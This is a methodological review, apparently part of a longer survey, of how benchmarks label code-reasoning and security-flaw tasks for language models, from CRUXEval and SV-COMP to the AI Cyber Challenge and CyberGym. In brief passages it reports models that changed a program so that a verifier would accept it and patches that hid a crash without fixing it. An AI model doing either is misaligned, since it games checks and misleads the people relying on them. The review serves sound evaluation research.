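*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca et al., 2026) concludes that context does not reliably help and sometimes hurts. On the same 237 functions, adding the callees' code reduced GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy from 74% to 54%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at about 98% or 99%. But every function in the test was vulnerable, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would score 100%. The extra code may have reduced false alarms, which this test could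 not detect.

These results are consistent with the finding that functions need context, because a model may receive the wrong code or fail to use the right code.

### Letting a model find the context itself

In a whole project, a model has to work out what it needs to read. *SecVulEval* (Ahmed, Shiri Harzevili and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five models, using a dataset of 25,440 functions with notes on the context each flaw requires. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best overall but identified only 37% of the required external functions and none of the required function arguments. GPT-4.1 wrote the notes with access to the fix, and a manual check found them about 83% accurate, so some apparent misses may be errors in the notes.

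The same study shows that a yes-or-no score can overstate a model's ability to analyze code. Claude's F1 was 54% for saying whether a function was vulnerable, but 24% when it also had to find the faulty statement and explain the problem correctly. About 40% of the test functions were vulnerable, so flagging all of them would have given an F1 of 57% on the yes-or-no question.

Newer models are better at finding the relevant code. *VulContextBench* (2026) tests seven of them on 111 code changes that introduced vulnerabilities, with the necessary context marked by hand. GPT-5.5 opened 73% of the marked code but cited only 36% as evidence. It may have used some of the code it opened without citing it, so the gap does not show how much it overlooked.

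*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested agents on a real production project whose flaws were not public, using either a minimal prompt or a detailed one that included a map of how the functions connect. The detailed prompt raised severity-weighted security findings by 86% for the small model Gemma-4-31B but by only 2% for GPT-5.5. Some of the gain may come from the changed instructions rather than the map. Even with the minimal prompt, the agents started from files rather than isolated functions, so the result does not show that GPT-5.5 can manage without context.

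Access to the project also makes it possible to settle many of the labels. Zhang and Chen's agent, which could build and run the code, and Risse and colleagues both reached a decision on 92 of the same 100 BigVul functions.

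## Questions about program behaviour whose answers are computed

A computer can work out the answers to some questions about code. Running a function shows what it returns for a given input. A verifier, a tool that proves facts about every possible run of a program, can sometimes show that no input will make the program crash or run forever. Evaluators who use these methods don't have to write each label by hand or take it from an annotation or a fix commit.

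### Predicting what a function returns

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, built a test from 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. This is a shortened version of one:

```python
1  def trim(text):
2      text = text.rstrip("a")
3      return text.rstrip("e")
```

In output prediction, the model has to work out what the function returns for an input such as "xxxxaaee". `rstrip` removes every consecutive occurrence of a letter from the end of a string. Because this input ends in "e", line 2 removes nothing and line 3 leaves "xxxxaa", but GPT-4 answered "xxxx".

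In input prediction, the model is given a function's result, "xxxxaa", and has to find an input that produces it. GPT-4 suggested "xxxxaae". The researchers had used a different input, but a script runs the function on the model's suggestion and accepts any input that produces the result. Exact match would have counted this answer as wrong.

Code Llama, another language model, wrote 102,000 functions with several inputs each, from prompts that each named one of 69 built-in operations on strings, lists and dictionaries. The researchers ran the functions to get the outputs, removed functions that were slow, random or heavy on arithmetic, and picked 800 of the rest at random. If these 800 end up in a model's training data, anyone can generate a new set for little more than the cost of computer time.

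### Working out which values depend on which

*CoRe* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models understand how parts of a program affect one another. If a line computes `total` from `price`, `total` has a data dependence on `price`. If the line runs only when an earlier condition is true, it has a control dependence on that condition. Information flow combines both kinds of dependence.

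The test uses 180 functions from programming contests, each 21 to 100 lines long and written in C/C++, Java or Python. The answers are only partly computed, because the team found full automation was not feasible. A static analysis tool proposed the dependences, two of the researchers checked them by hand, and a third settled disagreements. The agreement rate was 87.5%.

Models had to say whether one item depends on another and, if so, give the chain of steps that connects them. A separate question asked for everything that a given item depends on. These are some of the results:

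| Model | Yes or no (F1) | Correct chain | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.6% | 72.8% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7% | 84.0% | 50.3% |
| Claude 3.7 | 82.1% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 43.6% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9% | 28.5% | 3.3% |

Answering "yes" every time would give an F1 of about 64%, so Llama's 68.9% is only slightly better. The last column makes the models look worse than they are, because a list with one mistake gets no credit. For information flow, the correct list has 17 items on average. A model with a 95% chance of getting each item right would produce a perfect list of that length only 42% of the time, compared with 27% for Gemini.

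### Proving facts about every run

Running a program cannot show that it always stops, because an input that nobody tried might keep it going forever. This C loop is based on an example from Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*:

```c
unsigned int x = any_number();
while (x != 0) {
    x = x - 2;
}
```

If `x` starts at 6, the loop stops after three steps. If it starts at 5, it goes to 3, then 1, and then wraps around to 4,294,967,295, the largest number the variable can hold. That number is also odd, so `x` never reaches zero. Mistral Large 3 described the wraparound but answered that the loop would eventually stop.

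The programs come from SV-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers with about 40,000 tasks. Bayer and colleagues chose 500 of them, 100 for each of five questions: whether the program always stops, whether it can reach a line marked as an error, whether it misuses memory, whether a calculation can overflow, and whether two threads can interfere with each other's data. Half the programs for each question contain a violation. According to the researchers, formal verification tools established the answers. The researchers left out tasks that the competition lists as having incorrect specifications.

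Tools in the competition must support each verdict with evidence that another program can check. Bayer and colleagues asked the models only for the verdict, so a lucky guess counts as correct. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026), which uses the competition's termination tasks, favours a simpler kind of evidence, the condition under which a program runs forever. For the loop above, the condition is that `x` starts odd.

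### Near-perfect scores on very short programs

In 2024, GPT-4 predicted 63% of CRUXEval's outputs correctly when it answered directly and 81% when it reasoned step by step. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave 50 of the functions to deepseek-chat, which got 88% right directly and 98% step by step. On 85 functions from another small test, it got 89% right directly and 100% step by step. The 98% score reflects one mistake in 50, so the model's accuracy on the full set could be as low as about 90%, but even that leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

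Liu and Gao also extracted 1,257 factual claims from the model's reasoning and checked them automatically. None of the 337 claims about the program's structure was wrong. About 10 of the 920 claims about a particular run were wrong, for example because the model had miscounted the steps of a loop.

This is good evidence that the model rarely misreads a very short program, but weaker evidence about how well it understands structure in general, because the model chose which claims to make. If it overlooks a branch, it makes no false claim about it. When the same model judged 30 pairs of functions from PrimeVul, it got both versions right in only 10 pairs. Liu and Gao report that its statements about the code were again almost always correct, and that its mistakes were omissions and poor judgements. Adding facts from a static analyser raised the number to 11.

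Bayer and colleagues had a similar problem with small C programs. They first tried the regression tests of the verifier CBMC, where every model scored between 79% and 89% on 179 tasks. Each score has a margin of error of about five points, so most of the models are hard to rank.

They also describe CoRe as approaching saturation. This seems true of its yes-or-no questions but not of the questions that ask for a list, where the best model in 2025 got about half right.

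### Violations in programs of more than 100 lines

Bayer and colleagues tested 14 models four times each on the 500 competition tasks. The published percentages imply that 48 of the programs with violations have 101 to 400 lines and the other 202 are shorter. The first column of figures below is calculated from these numbers:

| Model | Violations found, up to 100 lines | Violations found, 101–400 lines | Safe programs recognised, 101–400 lines |
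|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 92% | 84.9% | 88.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94% | 82.8% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91% | 75.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 79% | 58.3% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 34.4% | 97.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 59% | 12.5% | 98.5% |

All 14 models found a smaller share of the violations in the longer programs. The researchers write that detection "collapses for most models", but this describes some models much better than others. Four models, three of them from Mistral, found fewer than one in five of these violations, while the best two found more than four in five.

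Mistral Large 3 called nearly every long program safe, and it averaged only 55.5% on these programs in the balanced test. The full competition set would hide this problem, because about 80% of its tasks have no violation, and with that mix the same answers would score about 81%.

Only 57 of the nearly 7,000 answers in the run that the researchers examined in detail were unreadable, too few to explain the result. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort the 1,069 missed violations by cause. In 44%, the tested model had not considered the input or path that triggers the fault. In another 27%, it had found the fault and then dismissed it. For example, one program writes 41 bytes into a 40-byte structure. Devstral 2 noticed the extra byte but called it acceptable because the program would not crash. The write breaks the rules of C, so the label is right. Devstral 2 was wrong about what counts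 as a violation, not about what the code does.

The results also depend on how much the models reasoned before answering. Most of them answered without an extended reasoning mode, whereas deepseek-chat's 98% on CRUXEval came from step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers turned on extended reasoning for Qwen3-32B, its overall score rose from 76.2% to 86.5%, which implies it found about 78% of the violations instead of 57%. Part of the contrast between the two studies may therefore come from how the researchers ran the models.

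### Length or the kind of code

The competition's programs come from many sources, ranging from hand-made puzzles like the loop above to real software. The study does not compare long and short programs from the same source, so the drop could come from length, the kind of code, or both.

Program length alone does not explain the figures well. Claude Opus 4.7 found 77.7% of the violations in programs of 101 to 200 lines. It found 82.8% across the whole range up to 400 lines, so it must have found about 90% in the longest programs. Qwen3-32B also did slightly better on the longest programs. There are only about 20 such programs, so these results may be due to chance, but they are not what one would expect if every extra line made the task harder.

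CoRe is better for measuring the effect of length, because all its functions come from programming contests. The share of correct chains was 8.9 to 15.8 percentage points lower, depending on the model, for functions of 81–100 lines than for those of 21–40 lines. The differences were larger, from 24.4 to 44.6 points, when Xie and colleagues grouped the functions by their number of loops and conditions. Longer functions usually have more of both, so the two effects overlap, but branching seems to matter more than the number of lines.

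In a more direct experiment from the same study, the researchers asked the same questions with the whole file in the prompt and then with only the function in question. Removing the rest of the file improved results by at most 5.7 points. Irrelevant text therefore lowers results somewhat, but by far less than the 47 points that Mistral Large 3 lost on longer programs.

Together, these results suggest that long programs are hard mainly because they have more paths to follow. Nobody has yet measured how much the code's origin adds to the difficulty of the competition tasks. Researchers could do so by comparing hand-made and real programs of the same length, or by padding the short programs with code that doesn't affect the answer.

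### The same questions about real projects

*Evaluating LLMs Code Reasoning Under Real-World Context* (2026) applies CRUXEval's two tasks, input prediction and output prediction, to code from real projects. Across six models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performance fell by 64% on input prediction and 52% on output prediction. The paper attributes the drop to functions that rely on one another, calls to outside packages, and complex data types, which are mostly absent from CRUXEval. The labels come from running the code, so bad labels are a less likely explanation for this drop than they would be for a similar one on BigVul or ManyTypes4Py.

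Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues combined both kinds of code in RE2-Bench, which has 1,101 problems, 195 of them from mature real projects. In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025), they report that average accuracy in output prediction fell from 72% on low-complexity problems to 36% on high-complexity ones. Accuracy in input prediction fell from 66% to 28%, but only from 78% to 61% with partial credit. Models apparently got much of a complicated input right but got a detail wrong.

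Models can also be less accurate on longer inputs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) has 400 cases, and the best setup predicted 93% of final outputs on shorter inputs and 77% on longer ones. It got less than 66% right when asked about the program's state partway through. These results suggest that real code is not always hard for a model, and that the difficulty depends heavily on how much work the program does before it finishes.

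Familiarity with public code could inflate any of these scores. *RepoReasoner* (2026) takes its test items from real projects and checks for this by rewriting them without changing their logic. Every model did worse on the rewritten versions. The original scores therefore probably came partly from recognising familiar code, although a rewrite can also make code harder to read.

### How a computed answer can mislead

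A run covers only one input. In the `trim` example, line 2 has no effect on "xxxxaaee", so a model that ignored the line would still predict the right output. Recorded call graphs have the same weakness. Liu and Gao found several mistakes in reasoning that still reached a correct final answer.

A static analyser considers every input but simplifies the program. Here is a small example:

```python
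1  debug = False
2  if debug:
3      level = 9
4  else:
5      level = 1
6  size = level * 2
```

Line 3 can never run, so `size` always gets its value from line 5. But in the CoRe prompt shown on their poster, Xie and colleagues tell models to treat every branch as possible. Under that rule, `size` also depends on line 3, and a model that rules out line 3 gets the answer wrong. The question is fair because the rule is common in static analysis and is stated clearly in the prompt. Still, the score partly measures how well a model follows the analyser's conventions.

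Cruder analysers can produce wrong labels. In a loop, a later line can affect an earlier one on the next iteration. A tool that reads the function once from top to bottom, linking each variable to its latest earlier assignment, would miss this. Models also do worse on such backward dependences. In CoRe, Claude 3.7's F1 drops by up to 49.5 points on them.

The correct answer may also depend on settings that the model isn't given. In the CBMC tests, some verdicts depended on verifier options, and others on the compiler or on how one reads the C standard. After Bayer and colleagues removed the problematic cases, 179 of about 1,000 tests were left.

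Tools also limit which programs a test can contain. To get training material, Bayer and colleagues ran an analyser called Soteria on about a million self-contained C files. It produced usable results for only around 34,000, partly because it ran out of time on other files or could not read them. A test built this way would leave out most programs the tool cannot handle, and those may well be harder for models too.

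Finally, a benchmark can remove parts of working programs and have a model replace them. DafnyBench has 782 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Each program includes a specification of what it should achieve. The verifier needs extra annotations, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop, to prove that the program meets its specification. DafnyBench removes these annotations from finished programs, and a model has to supply new ones. The verifier then accepts or rejects the result, so no label is needed.

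*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) found that 70 of the 782 programs did not compile. The originals had worked, but the method for removing annotations had damaged them. A model that followed the instructions and only added annotations had little chance on these programs. After the researchers repaired them, the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose by 3.6 and 4.0 points, or 28 and 31 programs. Both models still failed on more than half of the repaired programs, so these seem to have been harder than average.

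Banerjee and colleagues also found an error that inflated some older DafnyBench scores. Models sometimes changed the program instead of only annotating it, for example by starting a loop at `a` instead of `a+1`. The verifier's proof was then valid only for the changed program, and earlier checks did not reliably catch this. The researchers now strip the annotations from each answer and reject it if the remaining code differs from the original.

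### Twenty hand-written queries on two Java projects

A person can also write the question and have a tool compute the answer. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) does this with Joern, which turns a project into a searchable map of its code. The test has 20 requests in plain English, such as finding the public methods of a class or tracing how a web visitor's input reaches a database. Nine concern Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, and 11 WebGoat, a web application with deliberate security flaws.

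For each request, Narasimhan wrote a correct query in Joern's query language and ran it to check that it worked. A model's query counts as correct if it returns the same results as Narasimhan's on the same project, even if the two look completely different. This method takes far less manual work than writing out the call graph of a whole package.

Narasimhan compared three ways of using a model. It could write the query itself, fill in a structured form that a fixed program turned into a query, or work as an agent with several search tools:

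| Model | Writes the query | Fills in a form | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 58% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 55% | not reported |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32% | 35% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 35% | 15% |

Almost all the queries that models wrote themselves ran without an error, but fewer than half returned the right results, so a test that checked only whether queries ran would have given every model a nearly perfect score.

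These are older, mid-sized models, and the comparison between methods is less certain than it looks in the table. The program that converts the forms covers all 20 tasks, so the form method might do worse on a request that doesn't fit the form. The agents gave their answers as text, which the test compared with Joern's output, so some answers may have failed because of their wording. Each model tried every task three times, but there are only 20 tasks, so Qwen 72B's 15-point gain from using the form equals three tasks.

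The correct answer is also whatever Joern returns. An automated check confirmed that each handwritten query runs and returns at least one result, but not that the results are complete. If Joern misses a path from a visitor's input to the database, the reference answer does not include it.

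## Planted flaws and reproduced crashes in full-size projects

Labels taken from fix commits are often wrong, and the tools that compute correct answers work poorly on large programs. Researchers have three other ways to get reliable labels for security flaws in full-size projects. They can plant a flaw in working software, rebuild an old version that crashes on a known input, or have a model search current software and people check what it reports.

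### The dispute over planted bugs

Researchers planted bugs to test fuzzers long before they used planted bugs to test language models. LAVA, a tool from 2016, inserts bugs automatically. Its best-known product is LAVA-M, a set of four small Unix utilities. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018) gives their bug counts as 28, 44, 57 and 2,265, so one utility holds 95% of the bugs. The bugs are all the same kind, and each triggers only when four bytes at a certain position in the input match a random number.

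The same paper calls these bugs highly complex, because random inputs almost never trigger them. The chance of guessing four bytes is about one in 4.3 billion. But *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) points to experiments in which fairly simple techniques found all the LAVA-M bugs. Bugs that random inputs almost never trigger can still be easy to find, because the program has to compare its input with the random number, and a tool that monitors the comparison can presumably copy the number instead of guessing it.

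*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) found that programmers' accidental bugs were harder to detect than the ones LAVA planted. Later versions of LAVA planted more difficult bugs, but these still differed significantly from accidental ones.

The main argument for planting bugs is that evaluators know how many they planted, so they can calculate a tool's recall on them. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) makes this argument for evaluating static analysers and presents a tool that can plant many bugs in real programs the user chooses.

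Magma was an attempt to keep a known total of bugs but use natural ones. Its makers took 118 bugs that developers had already fixed and put them back into newer versions of seven programs. Hazimeh and Herrera (2026), in *The Impact of Magma*, give the programs' total size as two million lines and distinguish reaching a bug from triggering it. Suppose a function writes to position `n` of a ten-item list without checking `n`. Any input that runs that line reaches the bug, but only one that makes `n` too large triggers it. Even then, the fuzzer may not detect the bug unless the program crashes.

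Magma has its own bias. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that porting bugs takes manual work, which limits their number, and that only bugs that still fit the newer code can be ported. The method originally used to find the bugs also matters. If they were found by feeding random text to a program that reads JSON, most would be in the parsing code. A fuzzer that generates valid JSON and reaches deeper code would then look worse than it is.

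### Sixty-three flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test with planted flaws is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams had about 143 hours to find and repair flaws without human help. The systems combined language models with fuzzers and other tools.

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final using the organisers' data. The 48 scored challenges used 24 open-source projects in C and Java and contained 63 flaws of 34 types. Experts wrote most of these flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that models could not have seen the answers in training. A few were real flaws that turned up while the organisers were preparing the challenges.

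To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program misbehave, usually by crashing. The seven teams together found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the 2024 semifinal, they had found 37% of the flaws.

The 86% recall was originally 77%. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* still gives the earlier figure of 54 out of 70, but DARPA later corrected its count of planted flaws from 70 to 63. The correction raised recall by nine points, although no system had found anything more.

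The right way to count the flaws isn't obvious either. Five of the 63 are memory errors in the same function of a network tool and differ only by line number. Several systems treated crashes from these errors as repeats of one flaw and lost credit for the others.

### What the 86% measures

Much of the 86% did not need a language model. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same flaws, with up to six hours for each entry point that led to one, and it found 34 of the 63:

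| Language | Planted flaws | Found by fuzzing alone | Other flaws found by the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 |
| Both | 63 | 34 | 22 |

The teams therefore found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed, or 76%. This is a better measure of what the language models added, since most teams had built little else on top of standard fuzzing. Many of these flaws could be triggered only by inputs that followed a strict format or met a condition random changes would hardly ever satisfy. The organisers had made some of the C flaws easy so that they could test repair and the sorting of duplicates.

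Fifteen of those 22 flaws were in challenges that showed the system a recent change to the code, which was a large hint. The changes with a planted flaw had between 163 and 1,407 lines, while those with nothing planted had from 3,200 to over a million. A system could have told them apart by size alone, although there is no sign that any did. At least three flaws were artificial backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in a hacking contest, and a system could repair one of these just by deleting it.

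A system can miss a flaw for reasons other than failing to understand the code. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, needed about a terabyte of disk space once built, which may be why two teams' systems stopped scoring. One flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once threw away correct answers.

Planted flaws also provide little evidence about false alarms. The organisers sent out 13 warnings from static analysers, only five of them false. Three teams accepted a warning when it matched a crash they had already found. They could not reject any, because failing to crash a program doesn't prove it safe.

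Crashes are a better test of whether a model has found a bug than of whether it has fixed one. Zhang and colleagues gave two language-model agents the crashing inputs and asked for patches. Experts rejected 38% of one agent's patches that had passed every automatic check, and 46% of the other's. Some of the rejected patches hid the crash without fixing the cause, and one made an image library produce the wrong colours at edges. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the competition's organisers checked submitted patches by hand.

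### Flaws that nobody planted

Because the projects were real, they also had flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced that the teams had found 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, in ten projects. The organisers gave points for them, though a scoring rule that recognised only planted flaws would have treated them all as false alarms.

The 25 natural flaws that the teams found also allow a very rough check of whether the planted flaws were like natural ones. If the teams had found 86% of the natural flaws, as they did with the planted ones, the 24 projects would have contained only about 29 natural flaws (25 / 0.86). That seems far too few, given that Wireshark alone has 4.9 million lines, so the teams probably found a much smaller share of the natural flaws than of the planted ones.

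### CyberGym's 1,507 crashes

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 natural flaws that OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, had already found in 188 projects. Half the projects have more than 387,000 lines of code.

OSS-Fuzz saves the input that caused each crash and reruns it every day. When the input stops causing a crash, a developer must have fixed the flaw since the day before. Wang and colleagues searched that day's commits for the first one on which the input no longer caused a crash, which gave them the program just before and just after the fix. They then used GPT-4.1 to turn the developer's commit message into a short description of the flaw.

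In the main test, an agent gets the description and the old code and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. A script runs this input on both versions:

| Before the fix | After the fix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | No crash | Success |
| Crash | Crash | Failure, possibly a different flaw |
| No crash | Either | Failure |

This rule is much stricter than BigVul's, which labeled every function changed by a fix as vulnerable. It requires the flaw to cause an observable failure and the fix to prevent that failure.

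It can still mark a good answer wrong. In 759 cases, an agent's input crashed the repaired version. Some of these crashes came from nine previously unreported flaws. Others showed that the developers' fix was incomplete, so Wang and colleagues replaced the repaired version for 18 items. Those items make up about 1% of the set, but they include only the errors that an agent happened to hit.

The descriptions are a more likely source of error. Wang and colleagues removed items whose commit message was too vague or covered several fixes. They then checked 300 of the remaining descriptions by hand and found 96% adequate. At that rate, about 60 of the 1,507 descriptions would be inadequate.

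### Which flaws can get into the set

CyberGym includes a flaw only if a fuzzer reached it and a sanitizer detected it. A sanitizer is a set of checks, added by the compiler, that stops a program as soon as it does something forbidden, such as reading past the end of a buffer. Wang and colleagues accept this limit because memory errors make up over 70% of serious flaws in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.

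Many important flaws never cause a crash. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, that let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a website. A program that accepts a forged certificate keeps running normally. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) describes other cases in which a protection had been silently switched off. CyberGym has no items like these, so it doesn't measure whether a model can find them.

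The selection also removes flaws that fuzzers can't find. In the AI Cyber Challenge, fuzzing missed 19 of the 23 Java flaws, and language models were most useful on those 19. CyberGym therefore can't measure that advantage. But Wang and colleagues cite a median of 324 days for fuzzing to reveal a flaw in OSS-Fuzz projects, so an agent that needs an hour is still valuable.

### From 18% to over 90%

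The best early result on the full set was 17.9%, from Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 reached 22.0% on 300 randomly chosen items when it reasoned at length. Scores then rose quickly. The web page *CyberGym*, which reproduces Anthropic's figures, lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. By August 2026, several companies had reported more than 90%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*.

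depthfirst, a security company, argues that the test has stopped being informative. Some of the remaining failures come from descriptions that don't match the fix, or from inputs that trigger another flaw, so the gap between 90% and 95% may mean very little. The company is developing its own evaluation, but the 4% of inadequate descriptions points the same way.

In the main test, the agent is told what the flaw is and roughly where, so Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) is misleading when it describes the rise as models going from "finding" under 20% of the vulnerabilities to over 85%. Without the description, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the items instead of 9.4%. Even the 3.5% is hard to interpret, since an agent that found a different flaw in the same program would usually fail.

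Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) gives the agent no description of the flaw. It has 60 tasks that require crashing a program and 56 that require repairing one, all from after the period CyberGym covers. The best overall score in November 2026 was 80%, which is good evidence that progress on CyberGym does not come only from following descriptions. The agent is still told that there is a flaw and which program to attack.

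CyberBench also counts a refusal as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55% in one entry and 75% in another marked "CVP", which probably refers to Anthropic's programme that gives verified security professionals fewer restrictions. The 75% is the better measure of how well the model analyses code.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole sequence of finding, proving and repairing a flaw, with 920 flaws from 139 projects.

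### Having people confirm new reports

A model can also search current software for unknown flaws. These flaws have no labels at the start, so people have to check each report.

Anthropic has done this on the largest scale, in a programme described in *Project Glasswing* (May 2026). Mythos Preview searched over 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of its 23,019 findings as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be as severe as the model had said.

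These are the totals from Anthropic (2026), on its public dashboard, for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Produced by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms reviewed only 17% of the findings and confirmed 94.2% of those. There is no reason to think the reviewed findings were a random sample. In the May report, the published checks covered findings that the model had rated as serious. The precision of the other 31,590 findings is unknown.

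The software's maintainers did not produce the 94.2%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that "acknowledged" means only that a maintainer replied. It also says that the confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that the maintainers won't fix, so 6,009 is not a count of separate flaws. Of the 5,087 findings reported to maintainers, 3,225 went to them directly and may include false alarms.

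A patch is much better evidence that a maintainer agrees, but only 12% of the reported findings have one. Most of the rest may still be correct. Anthropic says maintainers are overloaded and some have asked it to slow down.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical. The security company examined 34 published reports to curl, a widely used data transfer tool. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, had confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities, and had not yet decided on nine. Precision is therefore between 18% and 44%, depending on the nine undecided reports.

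This doesn't refute the 94.2%, because the curl reports came from a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, and curl is only one project. It does suggest maintainers apply a stricter standard than the firms. A rejected report can describe a real bug that an attacker couldn't use. VulnCheck counts one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms among five earlier Mythos findings in curl.

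VulnCheck's other main figure, that developers have fixed just 217 of the 37,966 findings, is weaker. The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard gives 629, and most of the 37,966 had not yet reached a maintainer. *Glasswing* (2026), a check of the numbers by the German trade publication KIberblick, likewise concludes that part of the criticism holds and part rests on a misreading.

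### Why recall stays unknown

Nobody knows how many flaws Anthropic's search missed. If each of the 6,009 confirmed findings is a separate flaw, the search's recall would be 86% with 1,000 missed flaws and 9% with 60,000. Its precision would be 94.2% in both cases, and nothing on the dashboard shows which case is closer to the truth.

Two separate searches of the same code can give a rough estimate of how many flaws it contains. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 look for new flaws in 431 projects. GPT-5 found 22 and GPT-4.1 found seven, four of which GPT-5 also found. This overlap suggests that GPT-5 had a recall of 57% (4 / 7) and that there were about 39 flaws in total (22 × 7 / 4).

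This estimate is valid only if the two models find flaws independently. Flaws that are easy for one model are probably easy for the other, so the recall is likely lower than 57% and the total higher. Seven flaws are also very few to base an estimate on, and the search counted only flaws that cause crashes.

### Label error, coverage, cost and contamination

| | Planted (AI Cyber Challenge) | Reproduced (CyberGym) | Confirmed (Anthropic's search) |
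|---|---|---|---|
| Label error | Low for finds, high for patches without manual review | Low for crashes, about 4% for descriptions | Depends on who judges |
| Coverage | 34 types chosen by experts, C and Java | Mostly memory errors in C and C++ | Any flaw a reviewer accepts |
| Recall | On planted flaws | On selected flaws | Unknown |
| Main cost | Expert design | Computer time | Checking each finding |
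| Contamination | Low until publication | Grows with each new model | Low |

CyberGym is the cheapest to reuse. One run of the full set cost about $3,000 in 2025, and a script marks the answers. In the AI Cyber Challenge final, the teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, not counting the cost of the experts who designed the flaws. Confirming findings takes the most human time, and it has to be repeated for every new model because each one produces new findings. In October, Anthropic said it had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates in six months.

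Wang and colleagues tested CyberGym for contamination by comparing each model's success rates on flaws made public before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7% and 5.6%. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with only 142 newer flaws for GPT-4.1, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

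Nobody can repeat this check on recent models with the same items. The newest flaw in the set became public in April 2025, so a model trained on later data may have seen all 1,507 fixes. CyberBench's newer items help, and Vals AI now runs the agents offline, so they can't look up a fix during the test. The AI Cyber Challenge's flaws were new when the teams saw them, but DARPA planned to release the challenges publicly, so they will lose this advantage too.

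## How label errors, sample size and case mix change a score

A few formulas make the eight tests easier to compare. They show how much label errors, small samples and a different mix of cases can change a score, and when a worse model can score higher than a better one as a result.

### Wrong labels that fall at random

Suppose a test asks yes-or-no questions, a model's true accuracy is a, and a share e of the labels is wrong. Suppose also that the wrong labels fall at random, so the model is as accurate on those items as on the others. It gets a mark when it answers correctly and the label is correct, or when it answers wrongly and the label is wrong too:

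observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%. A perfect model scores 95%. A model that guesses at random scores 50% with or without the errors.

When a share e of the labels is wrong, the gap between two models shrinks from a₁ − a₂ to (a₁ − a₂)(1 − 2e). A ten-point gap becomes nine points when 5% of the labels are wrong and six points when 20% are. The better model still scores higher on average, but a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. With 20% wrong labels, the test needs at least 1 / 0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many items to show the same difference.

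*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) provides a check on the formula. A model had to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and 5% of the reviews had wrong labels. The model scored 90.1% on the labels with errors and 94.2% on the clean ones. The formula predicts a score of 89.8% for a true accuracy of 94.2%.

Type inference has many possible answers, so a model's wrong answer seldom matches a wrong label. The second term of the formula is then close to zero, leaving about a(1 − e). The ceiling is still 1 − e, but gaps between models shrink only by the factor 1 − e.

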